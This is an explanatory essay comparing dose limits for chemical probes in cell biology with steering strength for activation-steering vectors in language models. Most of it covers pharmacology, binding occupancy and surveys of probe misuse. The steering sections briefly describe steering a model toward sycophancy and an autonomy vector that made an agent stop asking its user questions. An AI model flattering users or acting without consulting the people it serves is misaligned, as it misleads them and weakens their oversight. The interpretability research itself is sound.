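# Concentration limits for chemical probes and steering strength in language models

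## Chemical probes, steering vectors and the warning about dose

A chemical probe is a small molecule that acts strongly on one protein and, as far as anyone can tell, on little else. Biologists add it to living cells to find out what that protein does. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the internal state of a language model while it runs, to push its output towards a concept such as refusal or flattery. Users of either tool must decide how much to add, and pharmacologists have found that a large enough dose can produce the expected effect for the wrong reason.

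### The case of MTH1

The protein MTH1 breaks down damaged building blocks of DNA before the cell can use them. Cancer cells suffer a lot of the oxidative damage that creates these blocks, so by the mid-2010s several groups hoped that a compound that blocked MTH1 would kill tumours and spare healthy tissue. Two related compounds, TH287 and TH588, seemed to confirm this. Both killed tumour cells and blocked MTH1 at tiny concentrations. *Targeting the nucleic acid oxidative damage repair enzyme MTH1* reports that 0.8 nanomolar of TH287 halves MTH1's activity.

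Killing cells took a higher dose of TH588 than blocking MTH1 did. In *The MTH1 inhibitor TH588 is a microtubule-modulating agent that eliminates cancer cells*, Gul, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) used 4 micromolar, a dose that clearly slowed the growth of human lung cancer cells. A micromolar solution is a thousand times as concentrated as a nanomolar one. Test-tube figures may exaggerate the gap between the blocking and killing doses, since a compound often needs a higher concentration to block a protein inside a cell, and Gul and colleagues themselves call the killing dose only "several fold higher" than the blocking dose. But at 4 micromolar, more than half of the dividing cells also had a malformed spindle, the scaffold of protein fibres that pulls the chromosomes apart. When Gul and colleagues disabled the gene for MTH1, the cells grew as well as before, and TH588 harmed them just as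 much.

Kawamura, Kawatani and colleagues (2016), in *Proteomic profiling of small-molecule inhibitors reveals dispensability of MTH1*, had already traced the killing to tubulin, the protein from which cells build those fibres. TH287 and TH588 both stopped purified tubulin from assembling. They also found two new MTH1 inhibitors that did not affect tubulin even at 300 micromolar. These blocked the isolated enzyme well below 1 micromolar and bound to it inside cells, yet it took 35 micromolar of one and 65 of the other to reach half of the maximum toxic effect. If blocking MTH1 were lethal, they should have killed cells at far lower doses. In earlier safety checks, the developers of TH588 had tested it at 10 micromolar against 87 other proteins, which did not include tubulin, and had seen little effect with few exceptions.

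*Targeting the DNA damage response and repair in cancer through nucleotide metabolism* still gives MTH1 a role in how TH588 kills cells. It describes two actions that work together: the compound disrupts the fibres, which stalls cell division and raises oxidative stress, and it blocks MTH1, which lets the damaged building blocks get into the DNA. The gene-removal experiment does not refute this, because a cell without MTH1 is already in the state that blocking MTH1 would create, so disrupting the fibres would be enough to kill it. Kawamura and colleagues' finding that extra MTH1 did not protect their cells is harder to reconcile with the theory, though they also report that a bacterial relative of MTH1 gave partial protection in the original study. Even if the two-action account is right, the first conclusion is wrong, because blocking MTH1 alone does not kill these cells.

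Blagg and Workman (2017), in *Choose and Use Your Chemical Probe Wisely to Explore Cancer Biology*, trace such errors to the habit of raising the concentration until a phenotype (an observable change in the cell) appears. That phenotype is commonly death. A compound hits more proteins as its concentration rises, so the higher the concentration needed to produce a phenotype, the less likely it is that the intended protein explains it. Blagg and Workman advise caution with any result from cancer cells above 10 to 20 micromolar, though TH588 misled researchers at only 4 micromolar.

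### Why a probe has to act on one protein

Pharmacologists call the protein that a probe should act on its target, and any other protein it acts on an off-target. In a probe experiment, researchers infer that the target has a part in a phenotype because the phenotype changes when the compound blocks the target. This inference holds only if nothing else the compound did could have caused the change. The inference is especially weak when the phenotype is cell death, because many kinds of damage kill cells. Arrowsmith and Workman, in *A conversation on using chemical probes to study protein function in cells* (2022), say that papers commonly report cause and effect after showing only that a compound blocks the isolated protein and that the cancer cells die.

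Chemists therefore set minimum criteria for chemical probes. According to *The era of high-quality chemical probes*, a probe must act on its isolated target at concentrations below 100 nanomolar and in cells below 1 micromolar, and it must be more than 30-fold selective for its target over related proteins. It also needs direct evidence of target engagement, meaning that it acts on the target in the cells under study.

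Even a good probe can mislead, so experimenters add controls. An inactive control is a close chemical relative that does not act on the target. If it also produces the phenotype, something other than the target is responsible. An orthogonal probe has the same target but a different structure, so it probably has different off-targets. The most direct check is to delete the target and see whether the compound still works. Blagg and Workman describe how this check discredited the case for another supposed cancer protein, MELK. Cancer cells tolerated its loss, and a MELK inhibitor already in clinical development still worked in cells without MELK.

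A selective probe can have broad effects. If its target is part of many pathways, blocking that one protein will change many things in the cell, and all of those changes still count as evidence about the target. The inference becomes unreliable when the probe also affects the cell by acting on something other than its target.

Drugs can be less selective than chemical probes. Blagg and Workman cite a survey of 392 oral drugs in which more than half acted on two or more proteins at concentrations below 1 micromolar. This is acceptable in a drug, and may even be desirable, as long as the patient gets better, but it is not acceptable in a probe used to find out what one protein does.

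### How a steering vector works

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The model in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) has 40 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token. In the standard design, one part of each layer, called attention, moves information between positions, and the other part works on each position separately. In an example from *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, attention lets the word "Texas" in the fourth position affect the computation at the seventh.

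Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and the next layer takes the sum as input. This running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Since every later layer takes its input from the residual stream, a change at, say, layer 15 can alter everything the model computes from there on.

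Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in the space of these vectors. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, use the example of code safety. The researcher runs the model on a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones, records the activations at a chosen layer, and averages each set. With μ₊ for the safe average and μ₋ for the malicious one, the steering vector is

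v = μ₊ − μ₋

On a new prompt, the researcher replaces each activation h at that layer by

h + αv

where α is the steering strength. At zero the model runs as usual, and a negative α pushes it away from the concept. An early version of the method, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), needed only a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands. If the safe prompts average (3, 1) and the malicious ones (1, 2), then v is (2, −1). At α = 1, a new prompt with the activation (2, 2) moves to (4, 1), which is near the safe average. At α = 10, it moves to (22, −8). The direction of the change is the same, but the activation is now off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike anything the later layers received in training.

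The vector v can also be impure, and no choice of α can fix that. The subtraction keeps whatever differs between the two sets of prompts, so if the safe prompts also happen to be longer or more polite, v will partly represent length and politeness.

### Control and explanation

People steer models to control their behaviour and to learn how they work. Taimeskhanov and colleagues list work on controlling refusal, hallucination and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Steering can also test whether a direction represents a concept. If it does, pushing along it should change the model's behaviour in the way we would expect from that concept. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues argue that interpreting a model's inner workings requires first intervening on them successfully. Their method multiplies activations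 instead of adding to them, but their standard of success is similar to a pharmacologist's. For the prompt "Rome is in", for example, the intervention should flip the model's answer from "France" to "Italy" and leave other tokens unaffected.

Steering a model to control its behavior resembles using a medicine, while steering it to learn what a direction represents resembles a probe experiment. The difference matters when judging results. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that on the two models it tested, no activation steering method beat an ordinary prompt without also causing more side effects. Someone who only wants control might conclude that they should write a prompt instead, but that wouldn't help someone who wants to know what a direction represents, because a prompt doesn't test the direction.

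Yap's experiments show that a direction in a model's activations can predict a trait without causing it. Yap trained simple predictors of five traits of an AI agent from its activations, then turned each predictor into a steering vector. (Machine-learning researchers call such a predictor a probe, but it is unrelated to chemical probes.) The predictors for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools were almost equally accurate. However, the tool-use vector made the model use more tools, while the risk-taking vector only suppressed what the model had been doing.

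The same experiments produced something close to the dead cells in the MTH1 story. Yap's autonomy vector is meant to make the agent act by itself instead of asking the user for help. At α = 2, questions to the user fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per task, while other tool calls, such as web searches, rose from 0.30 to 2.10. Above α = 5, the model collapsed and made no tool calls. One of Yap's measures counts a run as autonomous if the agent never asks the user anything, so by that measure alone the collapsed model would be perfectly autonomous. The collapse is detectable only because Yap also counted the useful tool calls.

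The comparison makes a testable claim that, in both kinds of experiment, the dose determines whether the experimenter can attribute the effect to the intended cause. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* provides some support, reporting that wanted effects and side effects generally rise together with strength. But steering may be unselective even at the lowest useful strength, in which case lowering α would not help. Yap's results give some reason to suspect this, since all five vectors mainly changed the model's disposition to act or to defer to the user, regardless of the trait each was meant to represent. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour often changed many others.

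Goyal and Daumé note in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that many papers study whether steering works, but few examine whether it alters only the intended property. Vocabulary may hide part of the problem. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use "off-target" for tokens outside the concept, and *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* uses it for tasks that the steering should leave alone. Both uses describe where an effect appears, whereas pharmacologists use the term for an unintended target that can cause the effect. A steered model can pass every test on unrelated tasks and still show the wanted behaviour for a reason that has nothing to do with the concept.

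### Who has compared steering with drugs

Several papers from 2026 borrow terms from pharmacology. Yap plots dose-response curves and looks for a "therapeutic window", the range of strengths between no effect and collapse. *Genesis Steering* (2026) calls steering strength a dose, and *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) includes a procedure for "dose calibration". Pinto (2026) borrows the most, using potency and efficacy in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* and estimating an EC50, the dose that produces half of the maximum effect. These measures are useful whether or not steering resembles a drug, and Pinto does not argue that it does. Jeong (2026) uses a much broader medical analogy in *Model Medicine*, which presents a clinical framework for diagnosing and treating AI models.

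Commenters on a 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, debated whether steering vectors resemble drugs. One compared a steering vector to a dose of LSD, which changes thinking more or less strongly depending on the amount, and which the person can notice and resist. Another rejected the comparison, arguing that drugs act on the general machinery of the brain, more like a change to a model's sampling temperature, which sets how random its word choices are. No drug, this commenter said, makes people believe that their name is "Jonas Jarlsson" or bring rabbits into every conversation. The first commenter granted much of this but still saw a parallel between dosage and the size of the vector.

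The objection is a good one against the comparison with LSD, but it is weaker against a comparison with chemical probes, which neither commenter mentions. A probe is useful because it acts on one specific target, and a steering vector is supposed to do the same. The probe comparison concerns what an experimenter can conclude when a system changes after a strong intervention. It doesn't require steering to feel like intoxication, or a model to have anything like brain chemistry. No fuller statement of the parallel seems to be in print, so the case for it has to rest on what each field has measured separately.

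## Why a selective compound loses its selectivity at high concentration

The pharmacologists' warning about dose follows from the way small molecules bind to proteins. A compound in solution keeps colliding with copies of a protein. Some of its molecules stick, and after a while they let go again. Let C be the concentration of the compound, F the number of free copies of the protein and B the number of copies with the compound attached. New binding happens at the rate k₁ × C × F and release at the rate k₂ × B, where k₁ and k₂ are constants for that compound and that protein. Given enough time, the two rates balance:

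k₁ × C × F = k₂ × B

The ratio k₂ / k₁ is the dissociation constant, or Kd, so B / F = C / Kd. Occupancy is the fraction of copies that carry the compound, B / (B + F), which gives

occupancy = C / (C + Kd)

When C equals Kd, the compound occupies half of the copies. A low Kd means tight binding, because a low concentration is enough to occupy half of them.

### What a higher concentration buys

Suppose a compound binds its target with a Kd of 10 nanomolar and one off-target with a Kd of 1,000 nanomolar, so its affinity for the target is 100 times higher.

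| Concentration | Target occupied | Off-target occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nM | 50% | 1% |
| 100 nM | 91% | 9% |
| 1 µM | 99% | 50% |
| 10 µM | 99.9% | 91% |

Raising the concentration from 10 to 100 nanomolar is worthwhile because it adds 41 percentage points on the target and only 8 on the off-target. Going from 100 to 1,000 nanomolar adds 8 points on the target and 41 on the off-target. Going to 10,000 nanomolar adds less than one point on the target and another 41 on the off-target.

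The compound's hundredfold preference for its target is the same in every row because it is a ratio of two constants. But occupancy cannot exceed 100%, and the target approaches that limit at a lower concentration than the off-target does. Once the target is nearly full, adding compound mainly increases occupancy of the off-target. At 10 micromolar the two proteins are almost equally occupied, so an experimenter who sees the cells change has little reason to attribute the change to one protein rather than the other.

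Raising the concentration from 100 nanomolar to 1 micromolar reduces the share of free target from 9% to 1%, but the compound then also binds half of the off-target. The one good argument for going above 100 nanomolar is that a cell may get by on 9% of an enzyme, so the phenotype may appear only when more of the target is bound. Even if inhibiting the target does cause the phenotype, an experiment at 1 micromolar can't rule out the off-target as the cause.

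### What thirtyfold selectivity permits

The minimum criteria for a probe require only that its preference for the target over related proteins be greater than 30-fold. The potency limit of 100 nanomolar can refer to a Kd or to an IC50, the concentration that halves a protein's activity. An IC50 depends on the test conditions, but it can stand in for Kd in rough calculations. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2025) note in *Recommended Tool Compounds* that chemists should also test the compound extensively on proteins outside the target's family, though the criteria set no numerical threshold for this.

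A probe with a Kd of 10 nanomolar for its target and 300 nanomolar for a related protein has 30-fold selectivity. At 90 nanomolar, it occupies 90% of the target and 23% of the related protein. Raising target occupancy to 95% raises occupancy of the related protein to 39%, and at 99% it reaches 77%. These percentages are the same for any probe with 30-fold selectivity, however tightly it binds. A probe that barely meets the 30-fold threshold will therefore give a fairly clean experiment if blocking 90% of the target is enough to change the cell, but the results will be hard to attribute to the target if nearly all of it must be blocked.

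Probes must also work in cells below 1 micromolar, but some lose their selectivity at that concentration. The weakest probe that the criteria admit has a Kd of 100 nanomolar, and at 1 micromolar it occupies 91% of its target and 25% of a related protein that it binds 30 times more weakly. A probe with a Kd of 1 nanomolar and the same 30-fold selectivity would occupy 97% of the related protein at that concentration, so the stronger probe needs a lower limit. For eight probes, *Systematic literature review reveals suboptimal use of chemical probes* (Sterling, Baker and colleagues, 2023) applied recommended limits that ranged from 100 nanomolar to 10 micromolar.

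### Why cells need a different dose from the test tube

These calculations all use the concentration at the protein, but the experimenter controls only the concentration in the dish. The two can differ greatly, and the compound GSK-J1 is an extreme case. It blocks KDM6A and KDM6B, two enzymes that switch genes on by removing a chemical mark from histones, the proteins around which DNA winds. It is potent on isolated KDM6B, with an IC50 of 28 nanomolar according to *Structural landscape of H3K27me3 recognition by protein domains* and 60 nanomolar according to *Therapeutic potential of inhibiting histone 3 lysine 27 demethylases*. But the acidic group through which GSK-J1 binds the enzyme also keeps it from crossing the cell membrane, so it is nearly useless in living cells.

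Chemists solved this problem by masking the acid as an ethyl ester, GSK-J4. Once GSK-J4 enters the cell, the ester quickly breaks down and releases GSK-J1. However, GSK-J4 only works in cells at high concentrations. Sterling and colleagues cite a cellular IC50 of 9 micromolar in macrophages, a type of immune cell, which is 150 to 320 times the IC50 values for GSK-J1 on the isolated enzyme.

A high dose in the dish is not automatically an unselective one. If the membrane holds back 99% of a compound, then every protein inside the cell meets only the remaining 1%, and the preference for the target survives. Proteins on the outer surface have no such protection and meet the full dose. With GSK-J4 there is the further problem that two compounds are present, the ester and the acid, and either could have off-targets of its own. One expert reviewer, in the Chemical Probes Portal's *GSK-J4* entry,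 asked for a broader assessment of both. (The Portal is a free website on which specialists rate probes and advise on their use.)

GSK-J1 also falls short of 30-fold selectivity once it is inside the cell. *Open access chemical probes for epigenetic targets* reports 15-fold selectivity over one related enzyme, and *Therapeutic potential of inhibiting histone 3 lysine 27 demethylases* reports 5- to 10-fold over the KDM5 group. By the binding formula, a dose that occupies 90% of KDM6B would occupy 38% to 64% of these related enzymes. The Portal still gives GSK-J4 three stars out of four, which counts as an endorsement, and lists no other KDM6 inhibitor. Biologists who want to block KDM6 enzymes in cells have few alternatives.

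Competition inside the cell also raises the dose. Most compounds that block kinases, a large family of signalling enzymes, sit in the pocket where the kinase normally holds ATP, the cell's fuel molecule. Compound and ATP then compete for the same place. If L is the concentration of the natural ligand and K its own dissociation constant, the compound behaves as though its Kd were

apparent Kd = Kd × (1 + L / K)

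According to *High-Quality In Vivo Chemical Probes for Protein Kinases Disclosed in 2024*, the potency criterion for kinase probes applies at an ATP concentration equal to the enzyme's Km, the concentration at which the enzyme runs at half its top speed. If Km is about equal to K, the factor in the test tube is 2. In a cell with 50 times as much ATP, the factor is 51, so a compound with a true Kd of 10 nanomolar acts as if its Kd were 510 nanomolar.

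Unlike the entry problem, this can ruin selectivity. If the off-target in the table above has no natural ligand competing for its pocket, its Kd stays at 1,000 nanomolar while the target's rises to 510, and a hundredfold preference in the test tube shrinks to twofold in the cell. The experimenter then has to raise the dose to reach the target, and the higher dose also fills the off-target.

Glocker, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *A Probe-Based Target Engagement Assay for Kinases in Live Cells*, compared the binding of two kinase inhibitors in live human T cells and in extracts of the same cells. The results agreed well for the cancer drug dasatinib, but dinaciclib needed systematically higher concentrations in live cells. Competition from ATP may be part of the reason, since extracts contain less of it. Glocker and colleagues also point to how well the compound enters the cell and where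 it ends up. Dinaciclib's targets work in pairs with other proteins, and earlier studies had found that how tightly it binds depends on the partner. An experiment on whole cells averages over all of these states, so it can't show which cause matters most.

The concentration needed also depends on how much target a cell contains. Suppose a phenotype appears only when a cell is down to 1,000 free copies of the target. A cell with 10,000 copies reaches that point at 90% occupancy, which takes 90 nanomolar of the compound in the table. A cell type with 50,000 copies needs 98% occupancy, which takes 490 nanomolar and raises occupancy of the off-target from 8% to 33%. Very abundant proteins can also bind so much of the compound that its free concentration drops below what the experimenter added.

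A concentration limit that works in one cell type may fail in another. The Chemical Probes Portal's *How to use chemical probes* tells users to ask whether the new cells make similar amounts of the target and the likely off-targets. Users may have to find the best concentration by experiment, measuring the probe's activity both on and off the target. The Portal also advises confirming that the probe reaches its target in the new cells, because proteins take on different shapes and join different complexes in different cell types.

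### Measuring whether the compound is on its target

Researchers make that check with target-engagement assays. In one example, Glocker and colleagues treated live cells with the test compound at nine concentrations and included a control without it. They then added a small amount of a tagging molecule that bonds permanently to the ATP pocket of many kinases. The tag couldn't attach where the test compound already occupied the pocket. They broke the cells open, isolated the tagged proteins and measured them with a mass spectrometer. The less of a kinase they recovered, the more of it the test compound had occupied.

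One such experiment yields a separate curve for each of many proteins. Glocker and colleagues could follow 126, of which 95 were kinases. The others included a transporter that pumps drugs out of cells and an enzyme called sepiapterin reductase, both of which bound compounds designed to block kinases. But the method misses any protein that the tag doesn't catch or that the cells don't make. For that reason, it missed several known targets of dasatinib, including BCR-ABL, the protein the drug blocks to treat leukaemia.

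Many assays measure something further downstream than binding. For a compound that blocks an enzyme, biologists often check whether the amount of the enzyme's product has fallen. The Chemical Probes Portal's *FAQ for Chemical Probes* ranks assays by their distance from binding, because a closer measurement leaves less room for some other action of the compound to produce the same reading. Cell death is about as distant as a measurement can be, and the Portal says that tests of cell growth or death are rarely specific enough to show that a probe acts selectively.

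If a compound fully occupies its target and the expected phenotype doesn't appear, the result is evidence against the hypothesis. Without data on target engagement, the experimenter can't tell whether the hypothesis is wrong or the compound never reached its target. Engagement data also help interpret a positive result, because the experimenter can compare how occupancy and the phenotype change with concentration. If occupancy levels off at 100 nanomolar and the phenotype starts at 5 micromolar, the target is unlikely to be the cause. The newer MTH1 inhibitors roughly fit this pattern, since they bound MTH1 inside cells but killed the cells only at tens of micromolar.

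### How reviewers set a maximum

The Chemical Probes Portal sets each probe's recommended maximum concentration through expert review rather than a formula. *The Chemical Probes Portal* (Sanfelice, Antolin and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the Portal proposes a concentration, specialists comment on it, and staff curate the figure from published data and can revise it when new findings come in. The Portal aims for three reviewers per probe. By late 2024 it listed 803 probes for 570 human proteins, and about 82% of the probes had been reviewed.

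UNC1999 blocks EZH2, an enzyme that silences genes by adding the mark that KDM6A and KDM6B remove. In the Chemical Probes Portal's *UNC1999* entry, one reviewer suggests using two to three times the cellular IC50 of 124 nanomolar to avoid off-targets that appear at micromolar doses. That range is 248 to 372 nanomolar, below the Portal's published limit of 400.

The Structural Genomics Consortium, a research partnership that develops and distributes probes, recommends up to 3 micromolar for the same compound, UNC1999. Sterling and colleagues found the discrepancy when they checked published experiments against the limits, and they had to score UNC1999 against each limit separately.

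A record from EUbOPEN, a project that assembles well-characterised compounds, lists four membrane proteins that UNC1999 also binds, with a Ki for each (a dissociation constant measured through competition with another compound). The occupancies below, calculated with the binding formula, show why the difference between the two figures matters. The second row treats the IC50 in cells as if it were a Kd.

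| Protein | Constant | At 400 nM | At 3 µM |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZH2, isolated | 4.6 nM | 99% | 99.8% |
| EZH2, judged by its effect in cells | 124 nM | 76% | 96% |
| Sigma-2 receptor | 65 nM | 86% | 98% |
| Histamine H3 receptor | 300 nM | 57% | 91% |
| Noradrenaline transporter | 1,500 nM | 21% | 67% |
| Sigma-1 receptor | 4,700 nM | 8% | 39% |

Data from the isolated enzyme suggest no benefit in going from 400 nanomolar to 3 micromolar. In cells, though, the higher concentration raises EZH2 occupancy by another 20 percentage points, which someone studying a stubborn phenotype might well want. It also greatly raises occupancy of the other four proteins in cells that make them. Many cells don't; the histamine H3 receptor, for example, is found mainly in nerve cells. But a limit for general use has to cover people who haven't checked which of these proteins their cells make, and 400 nanomolar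 looks more prudent for them. It doesn't guarantee selectivity, because even at that concentration the sigma-2 receptor may be mostly occupied.

The same compound shows how much measured selectivity depends on which off-targets chemists test. UNC1999 is 10,000-fold selective for EZH2 over 15 other enzymes that attach methyl groups, but its Ki for the unrelated sigma-2 receptor is only about 14 times its Ki for EZH2. It also inhibits EZH1, the closest relative of EZH2. *An orally bioavailable chemical probe of the Lysine Methyltransferases EZH2 and EZH1* (2013) introduced it as a potent inhibitor of both, and the Portal's IC50 values, 10 nanomolar for EZH2 and 45 nanomolar for EZH1, are less than fivefold apart. A biologist can use it to study the pair, but no dose will make it a selective probe for EZH2 alone.

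GSK-J4 also has two limits, 5 micromolar on the Portal and 10 micromolar from the Consortium's figures. Sterling and colleagues suspect that the higher limit comes from the compound's IC50 of 9 micromolar in macrophages. If so, the Portal's limit is below the concentration that produces half the maximal effect in those cells, and a user who follows it may see little effect.

Sometimes the control compound limits the concentration that can be used. The Structural Genomics Consortium's *Usage recommendations for probe A-192621 and control A-1806262* advises using both the probe and its control, an inactive relative, at no more than 300 nanomolar. The probe stays selective up to just under 1 micromolar, but above 300 nanomolar the comparison with the control becomes hard to interpret.

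A maximum concentration is an upper limit, not a suggested dose. Sterling and colleagues' first rule is to stay as close as possible to the concentration at which the probe has a confirmed effect on its target.

### Binding across a whole cell

A human cell makes thousands of different proteins, so a table with one off-target, or even four, understates the problem. In *Dual-Probe Activity-Based Protein Profiling Reveals Site-Specific Differences in Protein Binding*, van Bergen, Žuna and colleagues (2024) examined as many proteins at once as they could detect. They used PF131 and PF899, two close relatives of the cancer drug afatinib that target EGFR, a receptor that drives cell growth. Both compounds form a permanent bond with cysteine, one of the building blocks of proteins, and both carry a chemical handle. The researchers treated living cancer cells with equal amounts of the two for four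 hours, cut up the cells' proteins, used the handle to pull out the pieces that had a compound attached, and identified each piece by its mass.

At 1 nanomolar, van Bergen and colleagues found PF899 on only two proteins, EGFR and one other, and PF131 on 18. At 10 micromolar, they could quantify 476 binding sites for PF899 and 613 for PF131. The intended site on EGFR gave the strongest signal at every concentration, but EGFR's share of the total signal peaked between 10 and 100 nanomolar. Above 100 nanomolar, the intended site appeared to be full, while binding elsewhere rose substantially. The team put the selective range of both compounds at 1 to 100 nanomolar.

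The first table shows this pattern, but it fits the simple formula less closely than it appears to. The formula describes reversible binding, and these two compounds bind irreversibly, so their occupancy also depends on how long the cells are exposed. *Modular Vinyl Phosphonamidates for Cysteine-Directed Protein Targeting* reports that longer exposure to one afatinib-derived compound markedly increased its off-target binding. The number of binding sites can also overstate the number of disabled proteins. EGFR alone had five sites besides the intended one, and a site may register when only a small fraction of the protein's copies carry the compound. At low concentrations, the number of sites is probably an undercount because very faint binding goes undetected.

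A concentration limit avoids the hundreds of weak off-targets that a compound binds at a high dose, but it doesn't avoid a protein that binds the compound as tightly as the target does. At 1 nanomolar, PF899 bound a second protein, an enzyme called SOAT1. The signal from SOAT1 was no stronger at higher doses, which suggests that the compound had already filled the site. Any useful dose of PF899 will hit SOAT1 too. PF131 attached at 1 nanomolar to the proteins that carry ATP out of mitochondria, and at 10 micromolar it partly blocked the purified mouse version of one of them.

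Changing a compound's structure can raise its concentration limit. PF131 differs from PF899 by one small group of atoms, and van Bergen and colleagues attribute much of PF131's extra reactivity to that group. *Modular Vinyl Phosphonamidates for Cysteine-Directed Protein Targeting* describes another afatinib relative with a different bond-forming part. At 10 micromolar, it was almost ten times as selective for EGFR as one established compound and more than three times as selective as another.

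The off-targets also depended on the cell line. In a second cancer cell line, which makes less EGFR, van Bergen and colleagues quantified 563 sites for PF131 at 10 micromolar but only 87 for PF899, a drop they couldn't explain. Only 265 of the PF131 sites appeared in both lines, so mapping the off-targets in the first line would have revealed fewer than half of those in the second.

### Toxicity without a particular off-target

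At high enough concentrations, a compound can also harm cells without acting on any particular protein. It may damage membranes, react indiscriminately with other molecules, or clump together. Some compounds cause phospholipidosis, a buildup of fats inside cells that distorts many kinds of assay. Sanfelice and colleagues report that the Portal now flags the probes known to cause it.

The best evidence of how widely this affects experiments comes from toxicology. *Analysis of the Effects of Cell Stress and Cytotoxicity* (Judson, Houck and colleagues, 2016) examined the responses of 1,060 chemicals, including medicines, pesticides and food ingredients, on 815 assay measurements, each meant to detect a particular biological activity. Positive results became much more frequent across the measurements as concentrations approached the level at which cells showed stress or began to die. Chemicals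 that were toxic to cells within the tested range, typically up to 100 micromolar, produced positive results on a median of 12% of the measurements, compared with 1.3% for chemicals that were not.

The burst also appeared in assays that contained no cells, so dying cells, which change almost everything they do, can't explain all of it. Some of it must come from the chemicals acting directly on proteins, and Judson and colleagues list chemical reactivity, physical disruption of proteins and broad, weak binding among the likely causes. The binding formula shows how weak binding could add up. A protein with a Kd of 100 micromolar binds a compound very weakly. When the compound's concentration is 10 nanomolar, only one copy of the protein in 10,000 carries it, but at 10 micromolar, one copy in 11 does. If a thousand proteins bind the compound this weakly, all of them are slightly impaired at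 10 micromolar.

The gap between 12% and 1.3% may not be due to dose alone, because the two figures come from different chemicals, and those that kill cells may be more reactive to begin with. The sudden rise near the toxic concentration is better evidence that dose matters, and toxicologists have based a working rule on it. *The ToxCast pipeline*, which describes the software behind a large chemical-screening database, explains how analysts estimate the concentration at which each chemical's burst begins and can treat activity near or above it as a possible false positive. How strictly they apply the rule depends on what they need the data for.

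This kind of harm from a chemical probe is harder to detect than an ordinary off-target effect. Screening the compound against a panel of proteins can reveal strong binding to particular ones but miss faint effects on many others.

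## How often biologists exceed the recommended concentration

Biologists can look up a probe's recommended maximum concentration for free, but until 2023 nobody had counted how many keep to it. Sterling and colleagues counted by reading 662 research papers that used one of eight probes on cells. Four of the probes act on enzymes that modify histones and four on kinases, and all eight have three or four stars on the Chemical Probes Portal. Because the study covered only good compounds, it can't show how many people use bad ones.

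Sterling and colleagues checked whether the experiments in each paper stayed within the recommended concentration, whether they included the probe's inactive control, if one exists, and whether they included another inhibitor of the same target with a different structure, if one exists. Their "in-cell concentration" is the concentration in the liquid around the cells, as Workman explained to a puzzled chemist in the comments under Practical Fragments' *A rule of two for using chemical probes?* (2023).

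| Probe | Limit applied | Papers | Above limit throughout | Above limit in part | No inactive control | No orthogonal inhibitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC0638 | 250 nM | 54 | 70% | 13% | 98% | 57% |
| A-485 | 1 µM | 30 | 47% | 27% | 90% | 60% |
| UNC1999 | 3 µM | 49 | 35% | 29% | 88% | 53% |
| AZD1152 | 100 nM | 128 | 31% | 26% | none exists | 61% |
| AMG900 | 100 nM | 21 | 14% | 19% | none exists | 52% |
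| AZD2014 | 2 µM | 93 | 14% | 10% | none exists | 40% |
| GSK-J4 | 10 µM | 153 | 12% | 7% | 89% | none exists |
| THZ1 | 1 µM | 134 | 2% | 5% | 93% | 69% |
| All | | 662 | 22% | 14% | 92% | 58% |

A low limit is easier to exceed, which may help explain why 70% of papers using UNC0638 went above its limit. It can't be the whole explanation, because AZD1152 and AMG900 both block Aurora kinases and have a limit of 100 nanomolar, yet 31% of papers exceeded it for one and 14% for the other. Papers using THZ1 exceeded the limit least often, but THZ1 blocks the kinases CDK12 and CDK13 about as strongly as its main target, CDK7, so a team can stay within the limit and still not know which of the three it is studying.

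Four of the probes have both an inactive control and orthogonal inhibitors. Of the 267 papers on those four, only 11 (4%) met all three recommendations, mainly because so few used the inactive control. Only 19 papers did, so no more than 7% could have met all three even if every team had used the recommended concentration.

### What the 22% leaves out

The headline figure for overdosing counts only the 147 papers that exceeded the recommended concentration in every experiment the reviewers assessed. Another 92 papers exceeded it in some experiments but not all, and Sterling and colleagues classed these as partially compliant. In total, 239 papers, or 36%, exceeded it in at least one experiment.

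The reviewers also used the higher limit where two authorities disagreed. Only 5 of the 49 papers on UNC1999 stayed below the Portal's limit of 400 nanomolar in most experiments, and 72 of the 153 papers on GSK-J4 stayed within its limit of 5 micromolar. Under these stricter limits, at least 46% of all the papers exceeded the limit at least once.

A bigger gap in the count is that Sterling and colleagues ignored the concentrations used in tests of cell survival and colony growth, because researchers need to exceed the limit in these tests to draw a full dose-response curve. That is fair to the researchers, but it removes the experiments in which the MTH1 mistake arose. A team that raised the dose until the cells died, the habit Blagg and Workman criticise, would still count as compliant if its other experiments stayed within the limit, so the survey can't show how common that error is.

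Sterling and colleagues say that they may have missed papers and that some teams may have had good reasons for a high dose. They didn't try to judge those reasons, since many of the papers were outside their expertise. A study that breaks a guideline can still reach a correct conclusion. Workman, who directs the Portal, admits in *As research tools improve, our use of them must evolve too* (2023) to not always following the guidelines, for example when the right control wasn't available. Workman also notes that the survey didn't check whether papers gave evidence of target engagement. Munoz, one of the reviewers, told Workman that compliance with that guideline was also very low.

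By January 2023 the 662 papers had gathered 14,896 citations. Papers above the limit received 2,583 of them (17%), a little less than their share of the papers. Papers that left out an available inactive control received 7,744 of the 9,360 relevant citations (83%), and papers that left out an orthogonal inhibitor received 7,089 of 12,006 (59%). Sterling and colleagues counted only the citations, although Practical Fragments takes these percentages to describe how the citing papers themselves used probes. The counts give a rough idea of how much later work may rely on incomplete experiments.

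### What an inactive control can rule out

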